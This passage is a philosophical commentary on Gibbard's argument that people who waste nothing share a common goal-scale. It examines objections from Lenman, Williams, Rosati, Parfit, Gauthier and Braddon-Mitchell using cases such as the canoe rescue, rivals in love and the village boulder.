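Allowing lotteries fixes the proof. If people can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each has an expected value of 5, so (4, 4) is now dominated. If they can agree on a lottery with any probabilities, they can reach every point on the line between any two feasible points, which makes the feasible set convex. Nash (1950) also used lotteries in *The Bargaining Problem*, and noted that a fair bargain might mean letting chance decide who gains.

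The lottery has to be joint. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who can't agree whether to spend Sunday at the park or at the cinema. They can toss a coin, or let the weather decide. But if each of them tosses a separate coin, half the time one will be at the park and the other at the cinema. Gibbard therefore has to assume that people can coordinate their plans through a random event they all observe.

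A further difficulty is that the weights can be zero. If we move the quarter circle up by 5 and fill in the space underneath, its edge runs straight down from (10, 5) to (10, 0). The point (10, 5) is undominated, but the only weighted sum that ranks it highest gives the second person zero weight. That sum ranks (10, 0) equally high, although it is worse for the second person and no better for the first. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that one can always recover the undominated points by maximizing in rounds, using a new set of weights to break the ties left by the previous round. But someone who maximizes in rounds may give absolute priority to the first set of weights, and then no single scale of expected value represents their choices. This probably matters little to Gibbard, since anyone whose goal-scale counted for nothing would have good reason to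 reject the contract.

### What people would be agreeing to

The proof starts with a chosen point and finds weights that fit it, so it doesn't determine which point people should choose. On the quarter circle, weights of 3 and 4 support (6, 8), weights of 4 and 3 support (8, 6), and weights of 1 and 0 support (10, 0), where the first person gets everything. The numbers also depend on the units of the two goal-scales, and the proof doesn't make those scales comparable.

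The canoe case has unfair undominated results too. The fathers could agree that the first may favour his own children while the second must save the most children. Their expected losses would be 1.5 and 4.5, and no alternative reduces the second father's loss without adding to the first's. A common goal-scale would support this agreement if the first father's scale were weighted at least five times as heavily as the second's. With less lopsided weights, it would support a rule that both save the most. The second father could surely reject the unequal agreement, but only as unfair, because it isn't wasteful.

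The proof also doesn't show that people have to share aims to reach an undominated point. The fathers could agree on what to do and keep their separate aims. Each would promise to save as many children as he could, while still caring three times as much about his own. If both kept the promise, each would have an expected loss of 2, the same as if they had adopted the common scale.

Gibbard can partly answer this with his definition of a goal-scale as the scale that a person *acts* to advance. A father who always keeps this promise acts as if every child in the river counted equally. But he might follow the rule on the riverbank and still spend more on his own daughter's education than on anyone else's. To cover such choices, the contract would have to specify what he does in every situation, as the complete contingency plans in the proof do. If he kept a contract that detailed, he might behave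 the same way whether it gave him a list of actions or a scale to maximize, though the choice between them could still greatly affect what he thought he was doing and how he felt about the child he left in the water. Broome and Lenman have criticized the demand for shared aims.

People who share a goal-scale can still fail to reach the best result on it. In an example from his Harvard dissertation, Gibbard imagined a village of utilitarians in the path of a giant boulder. The villagers rescue as many children and possessions as possible, and each does the best they can given what the others are doing. But together they could have pushed the boulder harmlessly down the other side of the hill.

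The villagers need an agreement. Gibbard proved that if people with a common goal-scale make the best agreement available, and it is common knowledge that everyone will keep it, then each of them will keep it even if nothing binds them to. Someone who breaks the agreement while the others keep it can only bring about a result that the group could have agreed on. If that result were better on the common scale, the original agreement wouldn't have been the best available. The proof covers only finite models. It assumes that people start with the same probabilities, that they remember what they have learned, and that nothing of value depends on side effects of the agreement, such as what people anticipate or the effort of working out what to do.

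This gives shared aims an advantage over agreed actions. A father who has promised to save the most children but still weighs them on his own scale would gain by breaking his word, since his expected loss would fall from 2 to 1.5. If he counts every child equally, he has nothing to gain, because breaking his word would save one child and let two die.

### When the options change

Under Harsanyi's conditions, the same weights apply whatever options people have. Gibbard loses this result by dropping the condition that social choice be coherent. His variant finds weights for one set of options, and the weights could differ for another set. He acknowledges this in the appendix, and says that many contractarians would expect the contract's goal-scale to change with the circumstances.

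Nash's theory of bargaining shows how this can happen. When two people stand to gain from an agreement, the Nash bargaining rule selects the one that maximizes the product of their gains over what they would have without it. Suppose both would have 0 without an agreement, and the best available agreements lie on the line x + y = 10. The rule selects (5, 5), because 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest product on the line. If circumstances change so that the best agreements lie on the line 2x + y = 10, the rule selects (2.5, 5), because x × (10 − 2x) is greatest when x = 2.5.

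In each case, the tangent is the line itself, so the weights that support the chosen point are 1 to 1 in the first case and 2 to 1 in the second. These weights come from a change of units in Nash's proof. He rescaled both people's gains so that each was 1 at the chosen point, and then showed that no feasible point had a total greater than 2. In these units the rule maximizes a simple sum, but one has to know the chosen point before choosing the units.

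Gibbard suspects that contracts whose weights change in this way give people shares "according to [their] bargaining position", and suggests that this would make the contracts reasonable to reject. An example from Kıbrıs shows what Gibbard might have in mind. The European Union and a country that wants to join it are negotiating the tariff the country will charge on European goods. If neither side minds risk, the Nash rule sets the tariff halfway between the lowest and highest possible rates. If the country becomes more cautious about risk, the rule lowers the tariff to a third of the way up from the lowest rate, because a cautious bargainer has more to fear from a breakdown in the talks. It is hard to see why people who want to live together on fair terms should lose out because they are cautious.

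Contracts with changing weights also face an objection much like the one Gibbard makes to separate aims. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether two people face the line x + y = 10 or the line 2x + y = 10. If they wait for the toss and then apply the Nash rule, they will get (5, 5) or (2.5, 5), for expected values of 3.75 and 5. If they instead agree in advance to choose (9, 1) on the first line and (0, 10) on the second, their expected values are 4.5 and 5.5, which is better for both. On the second line, the second person gives up two units for each unit the first person gains, so it makes sense to give the first person their share on the first line, where the second person gives up only one.

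This is an instance of a general result. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a rule for choosing from any convex set of options must be utilitarian if it always selects undominated results and is linear. Linearity means, roughly, that people reach the same result whether they decide before or after they learn which options they have. "Utilitarian" here means maximizing a weighted sum, with the same weights for every set of options. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) found that, for two people, the linear rules that avoid waste are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

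Gibbard can therefore recover fixed weights without assuming that social choice is coherent, as long as people make their agreement early enough. The complete contingency plans in his proof cover what to do in each set of circumstances, so one undominated combination of plans needs only one set of weights. But if the toss goes against the first person, they get 0 from an agreement that could have given them 2.5, and may well want to reject it. Gibbard asks when people are supposed to be able to reject the principles, and leaves the question open. If they can do so only before they know their circumstances, he says, the test begins to look a lot like Rawls's or Harsanyi's veil of ignorance. The third lecture can do without the notion of a person's good, but Gibbard still needs people to choose before they know how things will turn out if the weights are to stay fixed.

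## Objections to requiring shared aims

People in a prisoner's dilemma can all have coherent plans and carry them out without making a mistake. So when Gibbard calls a contract with separate aims incoherent, he is criticizing the contract as wasteful rather than finding fault with anyone's plans. Decision theory can't show that being wasteful makes a contract reasonable to reject. Gibbard himself told Adler and Weymark that coherence alone doesn't require anyone to be moral.

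Conflicting aims alone do not make an arrangement unreasonable. Lenman gives the example of two people who want different countries to win the World Cup. They can't both get what they want, but football would be pointless if everyone had to support the same team.

### Rivals in love

Lenman's main example is Troilus and Diomedes, characters from the legend of Troy who both love Cressida and each want a lasting, exclusive relationship with her. Lenman thinks a modest social contract that lets them compete within limits would be sensible. Under it, Troilus may not abduct Cressida, Diomedes may not kill Troilus, neither may deceive her, and she decides whom to choose, if anyone.

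He then imagines a demon who wants to prove Gibbard's point. The demon makes each man push one of two buttons without knowing what the other will do. Their choices determine the chance that each will win Cressida by fair means, with Troilus's chance listed first:

| | Diomedes pushes A | Diomedes pushes B |
|---|---|---|
| Troilus pushes X | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 |
| Troilus pushes Y | 0, ½ | ⅓, ⅓ |

Whatever Diomedes does, Troilus has a better chance if he pushes X, and Diomedes likewise always has a better chance if he pushes A. They each end up with a chance of ¼, when they could have had ⅓ by pushing Y and B. Any chance above 0 and below ⅓ in place of ¼ would produce the same dilemma.

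Lenman asks whether the mere possibility of this dilemma shows that the two men should stop competing and adopt a common goal-scale that gives their hopes equal weight. He doesn't state an answer, but he clearly thinks it doesn't.

If Cressida were certain to choose one of the two rivals, their chances would always add up to 1. Nothing could improve both their chances, so they couldn't face a prisoner's dilemma over who wins. The demon creates such a dilemma by making it possible that she will choose neither.

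Without the demon, a common goal-scale that counted only the two men's hopes, and counted them equally, would give every course of action the same score, so neither man would have any reason to court Cressida. Lenman leaves her preferences out, remarking that Gibbard simplifies his own main example in a similar way. Gibbard could reply that the scale should count her interests too, and that she benefits from having suitors who try to please her. But Troilus would then be courting her to help her find the best match, and he should be just as pleased if that turned out to be Diomedes.

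The demon is also extremely unlikely to appear. Gibbard's argument is about prospects, so a dilemma should count against a contract in proportion to its probability. If the chance of meeting the demon is one in a billion, competing lowers each man's prospects by a billionth of the difference between ⅓ and ¼. On Scanlon's test, this loss gives each man a much weaker objection than the one Troilus could make to a rule that he must care as much about Diomedes's success as his own.

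However, rivals don't need a demon to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, because competition can be expensive. Suppose that winning Cressida is worth 10 to each man and that lavish gifts cost 2. If neither gives gifts, or both do, each has an even chance. If only one does, his chance rises to ¾. Their expected values are then:

| | Diomedes gives gifts | Diomedes doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Troilus gives gifts | 3, 3 | 5.5, 2.5 |
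| Troilus doesn't | 2.5, 5.5 | 5, 5 |

Each man does better by giving gifts whatever the other does, but they would both be better off if neither gave any. Dilemmas like this are common, so Gibbard's worry is more serious than Lenman's demon suggests. But the men could solve this one by agreeing not to give lavish gifts, while each still wanted to win.

Gibbard speaks of incoherence, but he ends his lectures more cautiously. He asks whether people may give special attention to their own concerns and responsibilities, and answers, "Doubtless yes, but why?" He says philosophers have developed many cogent answers. In his view, his challenge "does not end discussion", but anyone who allows separate aims must explain why the arrangement isn't self-frustrating. He made a stronger claim to Adler and Weymark in 2015, saying the argument "refutes the possibility" that people living under the contract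 would pursue somewhat conflicting goals.

If the common goal-scale serves only to choose a society's moral code, as Gibbard says he intended, the code might well let Troilus and Diomedes compete. But they would then act on different scales and could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, as they could under the modest contract. So Gibbard has to accept some self-frustration in daily life on this indirect version. If he can justify it by the overall benefits of letting people have their own aims, Lenman can give the same justification.

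### Projects of one's own

Lenman calls a requirement of fully convergent aims "bizarre and fantastic", for reasons he says readers of Bernard Williams will recognize. Williams, an English moral philosopher, set out these reasons in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In one of his examples, an unemployed chemist named George is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but his family needs the money, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Utilitarianism seems to tell him to accept.

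Williams objects to how utilitarians reach this answer, whether or not it is right. They treat George's opposition to such weapons as one preference among many, which he should set aside whenever the total comes out against it. But a person's deepest projects and commitments are what their life is about, and Williams thinks that requiring people to drop them whenever other people's projects change the total attacks their integrity. He also argues that nobody could have only the general project of satisfying everyone's projects, because there would be nothing to satisfy unless people also wanted more particular things.

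Gibbard can accept this last point. His common goal-scale combines people's interests, so it needs people who care about particular things. His argument also has an advantage over the usual utilitarian appeal to benevolence, since he tells people that their own aims would do better in prospect. But to improve his chance of winning Cressida, Troilus must become someone who doesn't mind whether he or Diomedes wins her. Once he has changed, he will care about the improvement no more than he would about an equal improvement in Diomedes's chance.

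David Braddon-Mitchell (2022), in *Freedom and Direct Binding Consequentialism*, defends the opposite view. Suppose someone could help many people form rich friendships, but only by having no friends of their own. If this had no other bad effects, he thinks it would be selfish to refuse, because a person who loves a value for its own sake should want as much of it in the world as possible, even if they have less of it themselves.

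This is a good argument about friendship in general, but people usually care about particular friends. Likewise, Troilus wants to be with Cressida, and happy romances elsewhere in Troy would not give him that. His aim differs from Diomedes's, and it is a mistake to describe it as part of a larger aim they share.

### What the tangent theorem adds

Gibbard's mathematical result may answer these objections if it shows that people who waste nothing already have a common goal-scale, whether they know it or not. Broome doubts that it shows anything so important. Gibbard reported to Adler and Weymark that Broome calls the result "the Tangent Theorem", says that it has long been known and is not really Harsanyi's, and denies that it establishes what Gibbard claims. Lenman describes Broome's assessment of the theorem's ethical significance as "rather negative".

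Ordinary trade gives one reason to share the doubt. Suppose two people exchange apples and pears until no further exchange would benefit both. If the set of feasible results is convex, the theorem guarantees that some weighted sum of their two scales ranks their result highest. But neither person was trying to maximize that sum, since each only wanted fruit. The weights describe their bargain but give neither person a reason to care how much fruit the other has.

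Adler asked Gibbard about feasible sets that aren't convex, where there may be no suitable weights. Gibbard replied that he hadn't worked through the complications, but that if people should all work for the same basic ends when the set is convex, he found it hard to see why they shouldn't when it isn't. His reply is reasonable if the convex case supports shared *ends*, but the example of the fruit traders suggests that it supports only an efficient result.

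### Rosati's criticisms and Gibbard's reply

Lenman and Williams object to requiring people to share aims. Rosati asks whether Gibbard's argument would persuade anyone who wasn't already a utilitarian. Her chapter mostly follows his second lecture, where he still relies on the notion of a person's good.

Rosati points out that people care about justice and desert as well as benefit. Even behind the veil of ignorance, someone choosing for her own sake might not want the greatest total benefit. She might want her basic needs met and the freedom to seek more, or she might want to rule out certain trade-offs between people, whoever she turns out to be. Rosati also answers each charge Gibbard draws from Harsanyi's second theorem. The charge of incoherence relies on a requirement of rationality that isn't obvious. The charge of weighing people unequally doesn't apply, because the chooser doesn't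 know who she is. The charge of preferring a prospect when another is better for everyone begs the question against people who value things other than benefit.

This last reply works better against the second lecture than the third. If someone cares about desert, her goal-scale includes desert. When one prospect ranks higher than another on everyone's goal-scale, it is better by the chooser's own standards, including her standards of justice. So in this case Gibbard isn't assuming that only benefit matters. Rosati's objection still has force for a person who refuses certain trade-offs altogether, because no scale of expected value can represent that refusal.

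Rosati also suspects that Gibbard's account is circular, because his plan for living together refers to people's good, which he in turn explains by plans of that form. She thinks these questions must eventually rest on something other than planning, such as what we know from pleasure, pain, love and the needs of a growing child. She finds it obvious that there is such a thing as a person's good. She also thinks well-being theorists can answer much of Scanlon's challenge by separating what we should want for someone's own sake from what that person values. For example, a soldier may want to throw himself on a grenade to save his platoon, but doing so isn't good for him.

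In his reply in the same volume, Gibbard agrees that pleasure and pain are part of a person's good or ill, but says the other cases are harder. Philosophers dispute whether it benefits someone to be gratified by a discovery that turns out to be a mistake, and whether it benefits you if a friend helps your children after your death. Gibbard thinks Scanlon is right to ask whether such questions have definite content. His examples show that he still needs an account of people's interests, but they leave the charge of circularity unanswered.

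Some of Rosati's doubts are about the theory of planning itself. Moral thinking feels to her like trying to work something out, not like forming preferences. She also recalls Philippa Foot's objection to the theories of the 1950s. If morality depended only on people's attitudes, a rule against looking at hedgehogs by moonlight could count as a basic moral principle. Rosati adds that if evolution gave people general abilities that let them discover abstract mathematics, perhaps those abilities let them discover moral truths too.

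Gibbard replies that moral experience gets its character from the moral outlook a society publicly accepts. On the comparison with mathematics, he says that people can use logic to get from correct axioms to correct conclusions, but that terrible systems of ethics can be logically consistent. How people get the axioms right is also a puzzle in mathematics, and he doesn't think anyone has shown that the answer is the same for ethics.

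Rosati describes Gibbard's approach as contractarian in method and utilitarian in result. Gibbard accepts this description and says it also fits Rawls's theory. Rawls's parties care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, so an indirect utilitarian would also recommend a high degree of economic equality. Rawls allowed that public acceptance of his principles might maximize average utility. Gibbard concludes that people who find Rawls convincing should find Harsanyi convincing too.

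He adds an example to show that Rawls needs something like utility. Suppose half of those who start out worst off become prosperous and the other half destitute. Their average income might look acceptable, but the chance of prosperity wouldn't make up for the risk of destitution. To decide how much insurance against bad luck a society should provide, we need to know both how much money each outcome brings and how strongly to want it.

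This is a strong defence of using a common standard to judge institutions, but it does little to support Gibbard's case for shared aims. In the society that Rawls describes, citizens with different religions, careers and families pursue different aims within just institutions. In his reply to Rosati, Gibbard doesn't return to the prisoner's dilemmas that were supposed to make such separate aims unreasonable.

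Another of Rosati's points helps explain the gap. Utilitarians often say that their theory provides a standard of right action, but that people might meet it best by thinking about something else. Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells people not to believe it or be guided by it. Rosati suggests that contractarians could make a similar reply if their contract turned out to favour utilitarian principles. A common goal-scale could likewise be the correct standard for a society without being anyone's aim.

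### Weaker cures

In the fourth chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives the best argument for the step that Gibbard leaves unexamined. He asks what happens when everyone successfully follows common-sense morality, under which people should give priority to their own children, friends and others with whom they have special ties.

In a case like his, with numbers added, two children each face four hours of pain. Each parent can either spare their own child one hour or spare the other parent's child three. Whatever the other parent does, each does better for their own child by helping that child. But if both do so, each child suffers for three hours, rather than the one hour each would suffer if both parents helped the other's child.

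Parfit calls common-sense morality directly collectively self-defeating in such cases, because when everyone follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well. He doesn't think this would refute a theory of individual rationality, which is about what each person should do and isn't meant as a code for a group. But morality is meant for everyone together, so a moral code that fails by its own standards when everyone follows it perfectly is failing at its own task. He concludes that even people who believe in common-sense morality have reason to revise it.

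Parfit's main revision applies only when the usual priorities are self-defeating. In those cases, people should do what would better achieve everyone's aims, at least if enough others will do the same. Otherwise, they may go on giving priority to their own children. Parfit also considers a simpler revision, under which people always do what best achieves everyone's aims. This is close to Gibbard's common goal-scale, but it also applies to many other cases, where the usual priorities are not self-defeating.

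The narrow revision doesn't fully answer Gibbard, because whether it applies depends on when people ask if they face a dilemma. After the accident, the father on the riverbank can save his own child, which is better by his standards and worse by the absent father's. Common-sense morality doesn't make things worse for both of them, so Parfit's revision doesn't apply. Both expect to lose by favouring their own children only before the accident, when either man might be the one on the bank. To cover this case, Parfit would have to extend the revision to people's prospects before they know their roles. Each extension of this kind would bring the revision closer to the sweeping version.

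David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) proposes instead that people keep their own aims but change how they pursue them. A straightforward maximizer always does what best serves their own aims, whereas a constrained maximizer cooperates with people who are likely to cooperate in return, even when cheating would pay, as long as the terms are reasonably fair and efficient. Gauthier argues that self-interested people would do better to become constrained maximizers if constrained maximizers can usually recognize one another.

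We can work out what this requires in the demon's game. Suppose that a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*, which raises each one's chance of success from ¼ to ⅓. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the straightforward one cheats them with probability *q*, so that one gets ½ and the other gets 0. In all other meetings, both get ¼. The two dispositions then have these expected results:

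- constrained: ¼ + (1/12)*rp* − ¼(1 − *r*)*q*;
- straightforward: ¼ + ¼*rq*.

The constrained disposition is better when *rp* is greater than 3*q*, where *r* is the share of the population that is constrained, *p* is the chance that constrained people recognize each other, and *q* is the chance that they are cheated. If half the population is constrained, constrained people must be more than six times as likely to recognize each other as to be cheated. Gauthier's solution therefore depends on how well people can judge one another's character.

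If their agreement works, Troilus and Diomedes push Y and B while each still wants to win. The agreement wastes nothing, so Gibbard can't reject it as self-frustrating. He could say that a person who turns down a chance to gain by cheating is no longer acting to maximize their original goal-scale. By his definition, that person would have either a new goal-scale or incoherent plans. But even if both men adopt new scales that give weight to keeping fair bargains, their scales can still differ.

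Gibbard's stronger objection is to the terms of Gauthier's contract. Gauthier thinks they should reflect people's bargaining positions, so those with more to offer, or less to lose, can get more. Gibbard would have people agree before anyone knows who has such advantages, though he admits that justifying this may take arguments beyond those in his lectures. His case against Gauthier therefore rests on fairness and doesn't depend on the prisoner's dilemma.

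The simplest solution is a specific agreement, such as the rivals' agreement to stop giving lavish gifts. This works when people can foresee a dilemma and would both gain from avoiding it, but it works less well when only one person can act at a time. Suppose a neighbour could do you a favour that would leave them worse off by 1 and you better off by 3. If they care only about themselves, they have no reason to agree to that favour alone, but they do have a reason to accept a general rule under which you would do the same for them.

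Such a rule need not require equal concern. Suppose that two neighbours will each have the chance to do the other four favours. The giver loses 1 unit per favour, and the recipient gains 1½, 2, 3 and 5 units from the four favours. If they do every favour, each gains 11½ and loses 4, for a net gain of 7½. If they do only the favours that give the recipient at least three times what the giver loses, each gains 8 and loses 2, for a net gain of 6. The limited rule secures 80% of the possible net gain and still lets each neighbour put themselves first when the other would gain less.

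Gibbard could ask why they should give up the other 1½. By his theorem, they can avoid all such waste only by acting in a way that ranks highest on some common scale. The neighbours might answer that they value time and attention for their own lives, without considering every favour whose benefit would slightly outweigh its burden. If their scales already include that value, the sums need correcting, and the limited rule may not be wasteful. If not, they must explain why it should count for more than the 1½ they are each giving up.

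## Whether people would keep the agreement

Gibbard has so far assumed that the fathers keep every promise they make, and he calls this assumption a severe limitation. In the canoe case, a father who has promised to save the other man's two children must let his own child drown to keep his promise. He might be moved to keep it by the thought that the other man would have done the same for him. Gibbard calls this motive fair reciprocity and sees two ways it could fail. It may be too weak to make a father let his child drown. Or the father may suspect that it would have been too weak to move the other man, and then he has nothing to reciprocate.

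Rawls called this kind of difficulty the "strains of commitment". People who choose terms for living together have to consider whether they could still keep those terms if things turned out badly for them.

### What fathers can be trusted to do

Gibbard therefore asks what people would agree to if they could make only agreements they would have strong enough motives to keep. The answer depends on psychology. If few fathers would let their own child drown to keep a promise, people could not make an agreement to save as many children as possible. They would have to settle for a rule that lets each man save his own. Gibbard calls this a possible contractarian excuse for the father who saves his own child when utilitarianism seems to forbid it.

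The excuse doesn't follow from fathers' unreliability alone. Suppose each father keeps the promise with probability *q* and otherwise saves his own child. On average he loses *q* children when he is on the bank and 2(1 − *q*) when he is away, so his expected loss is 1 − ½*q*. If both men save their own first, each expects to lose one child. So even a promise that fathers usually break leads to a lower expected loss than no promise, as long as breaking it does no further harm.

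The trouble is that the gains go to the wrong people. Compare a father who is certain to keep his promise with one who is certain to break it:

| Chance that the other father keeps his promise | Expected loss if you keep yours | Expected loss if you break yours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 |
| ½ | 1 | ½ |
| ¼ | 1¼ | ¾ |

If the other man is more likely to break his word than keep it, a reliable father does worse than he would with no agreement. He could reasonably complain that he is making a sacrifice for people who wouldn't make it for him. A utilitarian would still favour the agreement, because it saves more children overall. A self-interested person would also favour it if he chose behind a veil that hid his own reliability. Gibbard gets a different answer only because he limits himself to agreements that everyone would keep.

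The excuse is also a fragile defence of the father. Most people who think he may save his daughter don't regard this as a concession to weakness. On Gibbard's account, he would lose that permission if upbringing or the law could make fathers reliable enough. Rawls's parties expect some people to break the rules, so they too must provide for education and enforcement, and must choose principles that people would keep supporting once they had lived under them.

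### Kamm's comment and Gibbard's replies

Frances Kamm's comment "Should You Save This Child?", in the 2008 book, discusses intuitions, contractualism and the strains of commitment. Kamm is known for arguing from detailed intuitions about cases, and Lenman describes three replies that Gibbard makes to arguments of this general kind.

Critics often say that utilitarians fail to respect people, because they would override one person's rights to benefit others. Gibbard follows Frankena, who argued that nobody can tell what respecting a person involves until they have settled what morality requires, so respect can't be the basis of morality. This is a good reply to critics who appeal to respect without explaining it. But Gibbard himself starts from a plan to live with others in mutual respect, so he also needs to explain what respect involves. He explains it through terms that no one could reasonably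 reject, and Kamm's side is equally free to explain it through rights.

Gibbard also answers the old objection that a utilitarian would have to approve of slavery if it produced the most good. He replies, much as R. M. Hare often did, that anyone who takes that possibility seriously must either show "a blindness to what slavery is" or trust snap intuitions about fantastic situations. This reply makes it unlikely that utilitarians will ever have to defend slavery. It does less to explain why slavery is wrong, since many people think it would be wrong however much good it produced. Gibbard also can't ignore fantastic situations altogether, because in his first lecture he asks people to have coherent plans even for forced games of Russian roulette. He can consistently say that people should plan for such cases while distrusting their first reactions to them, but then he should also distrust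 first reactions that favour his own view.

The third reply concerns imagined cases in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing several people by killing one. Gibbard suggests that people's reactions to these cases partly reflect squeamishness about killing someone close by, with their own hands. That may be true of pushing a man in front of a trolley, but it has little bearing on the father, who is not killing anyone. Love and a sense of responsibility for his child hold him back, and people usually still endorse those feelings on reflection.

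### When everyone shares the aim

Gibbard's theorem about agreements seems to show how people could avoid the strains, since people who share a goal-scale will keep their best agreement without being bound to it. This holds only if it is common knowledge that everyone will keep the agreement, meaning that everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The village in the path of the boulder shows how much depends on that knowledge. Suppose there are ten villagers and twenty children. Each villager can carry one child to safety, or all ten can push the boulder aside and save all twenty. If even one villager doesn't push, the boulder keeps coming and those who pushed save nobody. Compared with carrying a child, pushing saves nineteen more children if the other nine villagers push, and one fewer if any of them doesn't. Pushing is therefore the better choice only if the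 chance that all nine others push is greater than 1/20.

That condition can be hard to satisfy. Suppose each of the other nine villagers has an independent 70% chance of pushing. The chance that all nine will push is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. Each villager should then pick up a child and run, and ten children die. The villagers care about the same thing and make no mistake, but they lack the assurance about each other that the theorem assumes.

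The theorem also excludes cases in which people's expectations themselves do good or harm. Suppose the villagers agree to burn down the house of anyone who steals, and the threat prevents nearly all theft. Somebody steals anyway, and nobody else will ever learn whether the villagers carried out the threat. Burning the house would now only do more damage, so villagers who want the best result will leave it standing. But they could not have agreed in advance to make the threat and not carry it out, because a threat that everybody knew to be empty would not deter anyone. People with a common aim would therefore break the best agreement they could have made here.

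The theorem also requires people to start with the same probabilities, and Gibbard mentions a discouraging result of Broome's about people who don't. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only people who always act on the common scale, which excludes a father who still cares three times as much about his own child. For the theorem to cover him, he would first have to care about every child in the river equally. Keeping his promise on the riverbank would then be no struggle, but he would already have faced the strain of learning to care equally.

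### Codes that don't tell people to maximize

Gibbard accepts that no society gets perfect compliance, and that even partial compliance takes considerable effort. Sidgwick knew this and still held that each act should produce the most good. Other utilitarians responded by separating the reason for having a moral code from what the code requires. In Brandt's rule utilitarianism, which Harsanyi endorsed, people should follow the code that would do the most good if their society adopted it. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, people choose principles by asking what would produce the most good. At the intuitive level, where they spend most of their lives, they follow principles about honesty, promises and family without doing that calculation.

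A code of this kind could tell parents to put their own children first. Suppose one father in 10,000 is ever in an accident like the one in the canoe case, and that fathers taught to save as many children as possible would do so a quarter of the time. By the earlier formula, the teaching would reduce each father's expected loss in an accident from 1 to ⅞. Averaged over all fathers, the gain is 1/80,000 of a child's life per father. If the only way to teach the rule were to weaken parents' attachment to their own children, families would be worse off every day. A utilitarian could easily conclude that the teaching did more harm than good.

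This defence of the father rests on the claim that a society of parents like him goes better than the alternatives, not on the claim that he is too weak to do better. The same reasoning might support rights and respect for autonomy. In his 2022 reply, Gibbard adds that an indirect utilitarian could share Rawls's wish for principles simple enough to serve as a public standard and stable enough to keep people's support.

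Such codes still run into trouble when only some people follow them. Gibbard's example is a vote on a plan to distribute income more equally. If all the plan's supporters voted, they would do a great deal of good, but if few of them will, each could do more good by doing something else that day. Under a simple version of rule utilitarianism, a supporter should vote even if nobody else will, which seems pointless. Rawls answers that the supporter owes nothing, because there is nothing to reciprocate. Gibbard doubts that any version of indirect utilitarianism avoids all such dilemmas, but he doesn't think they refute it, because he believes every comprehensive moral view faces them.

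Braddon-Mitchell has a more basic objection to indirect views. If people should follow a rule because it produces the most good, they have the same reason to break it whenever breaking it would produce more. Defenders could reply that the best rule never conflicts with the best act, but then the rule adds nothing to act utilitarianism. If they reply instead that following the rule matters in itself, they have given up judging things by their consequences. One could also judge rules and acts separately, so that the father who saves his daughter has the right character but does the wrong thing. Braddon-Mitchell finds this unsatisfying because people sometimes think such an act is required, and saying that morality requires someone to do wrong is close to a contradiction.

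### Binding oneself

Braddon-Mitchell's own solution keeps the principle that the right act is the one with the best expected results, but changes what counts as an available act. He borrows Gauthier's example of a drug that makes people fight back fiercely when attacked. Fighting back does more harm than running away, so an undrugged person should run. But thugs who see someone take the drug will probably leave that person alone, so taking it may be the best thing to do. If thugs attack anyway, the drugged person can no longer run, and the best available act is to fight in the least harmful way. Braddon-Mitchell concludes that a drugged person who does this acts rightly. The drug works through what other people expect, as the villagers' threat does, which is why it helps where Gibbard's theorem fails.

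He thinks moral training can work like the drug. A weak disposition is a rule of thumb that a person can set aside after noticing that a case is unusual, but a strong one removes options, so the person can't seriously consider them even when they would do more good. Suppose the father's upbringing gave him a strong disposition to protect his own child, and that parents with this disposition do more good over their lives than those without it. Leaving her to drown is then no longer among his options, and he acts rightly when he saves her.

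Gibbard welcomes much of this but doubts that such training removes an option. Like Braddon-Mitchell, he believes that people can choose freely even if their actions have causes. On this kind of view, someone can do something if, roughly, they would succeed if they tried. The father could reach the two nearer children if he tried. He won't reach them because he won't try, which is a fact about his motives, and a moral theory is supposed to assess motives.

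If motives can remove options, they may also excuse too much. Braddon-Mitchell considers a man who has deliberately hardened his heart against the poor until he can no longer give to charity. When a collector calls, the best he can still do is refuse politely, so his polite refusal is right. Braddon-Mitchell accepts this and blames the man's earlier decision to harden his heart. Gibbard tells a similar story about a surgeon, Dr. Krankheit, who neither anaesthetizes his patient nor operates. The surgeon says he was right not to anaesthetize because he wasn't going to operate, and right not to operate because the patient was awake. Both philosophers would judge the whole course of action, not each step separately.

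Braddon-Mitchell also asks what happens if people can undo their training. If a pill would let the father save the two strangers' children, a utilitarian might tell him to take it. Braddon-Mitchell answers that where such pills exist, a good upbringing would usually dispose people to refuse them. He allows an exception for extreme cases, such as when the long-term welfare of the whole world depends on taking the pill.

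If the two fathers could instead bind themselves, by training, to save as many children as possible, each could rely on the other and the strains of commitment would disappear. But a father who binds himself alone has an expected loss of 1½ children, half a child more than if neither had done so, so he would want to bind himself only if the other did too. Gibbard points out that such conditions are hard to get right. If every voter resolves to vote only if enough others do, they all keep their resolution when nobody votes. A better condition would be that everyone else is in fact bound, but each person would then have to know that the others were. Gibbard thinks this is one of the main reasons people need institutions, though he adds that they also need forms of cooperation that no institution could formally set up. A promise to let one's own child drown is probably one of these, since few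 courts would enforce it.

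## Agreement among people who disagree about facts and values

The two fathers in the canoe case care about their own children in the same way and accept the same odds of being the one on the bank. Rawls wanted terms for people who disagree about much more, including what is worth wanting in life. Gibbard takes up this problem near the end of his third lecture and says he would love to finish with a solution but can't. He thinks nobody else, including Rawls, has a compelling one either.

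### Views to accommodate

Rawls limited the problem to views that are reasonable, even if mistaken. Gibbard explains "reasonable" in terms of planning, as he does other normative words. To treat a view as reasonable is to be willing to accommodate it. This means wanting to live with the people who hold it on terms they can accept, and defending those terms without relying on an answer to the disputed question. It also means preferring such terms to imposing one's own, even when one has the power to impose them.

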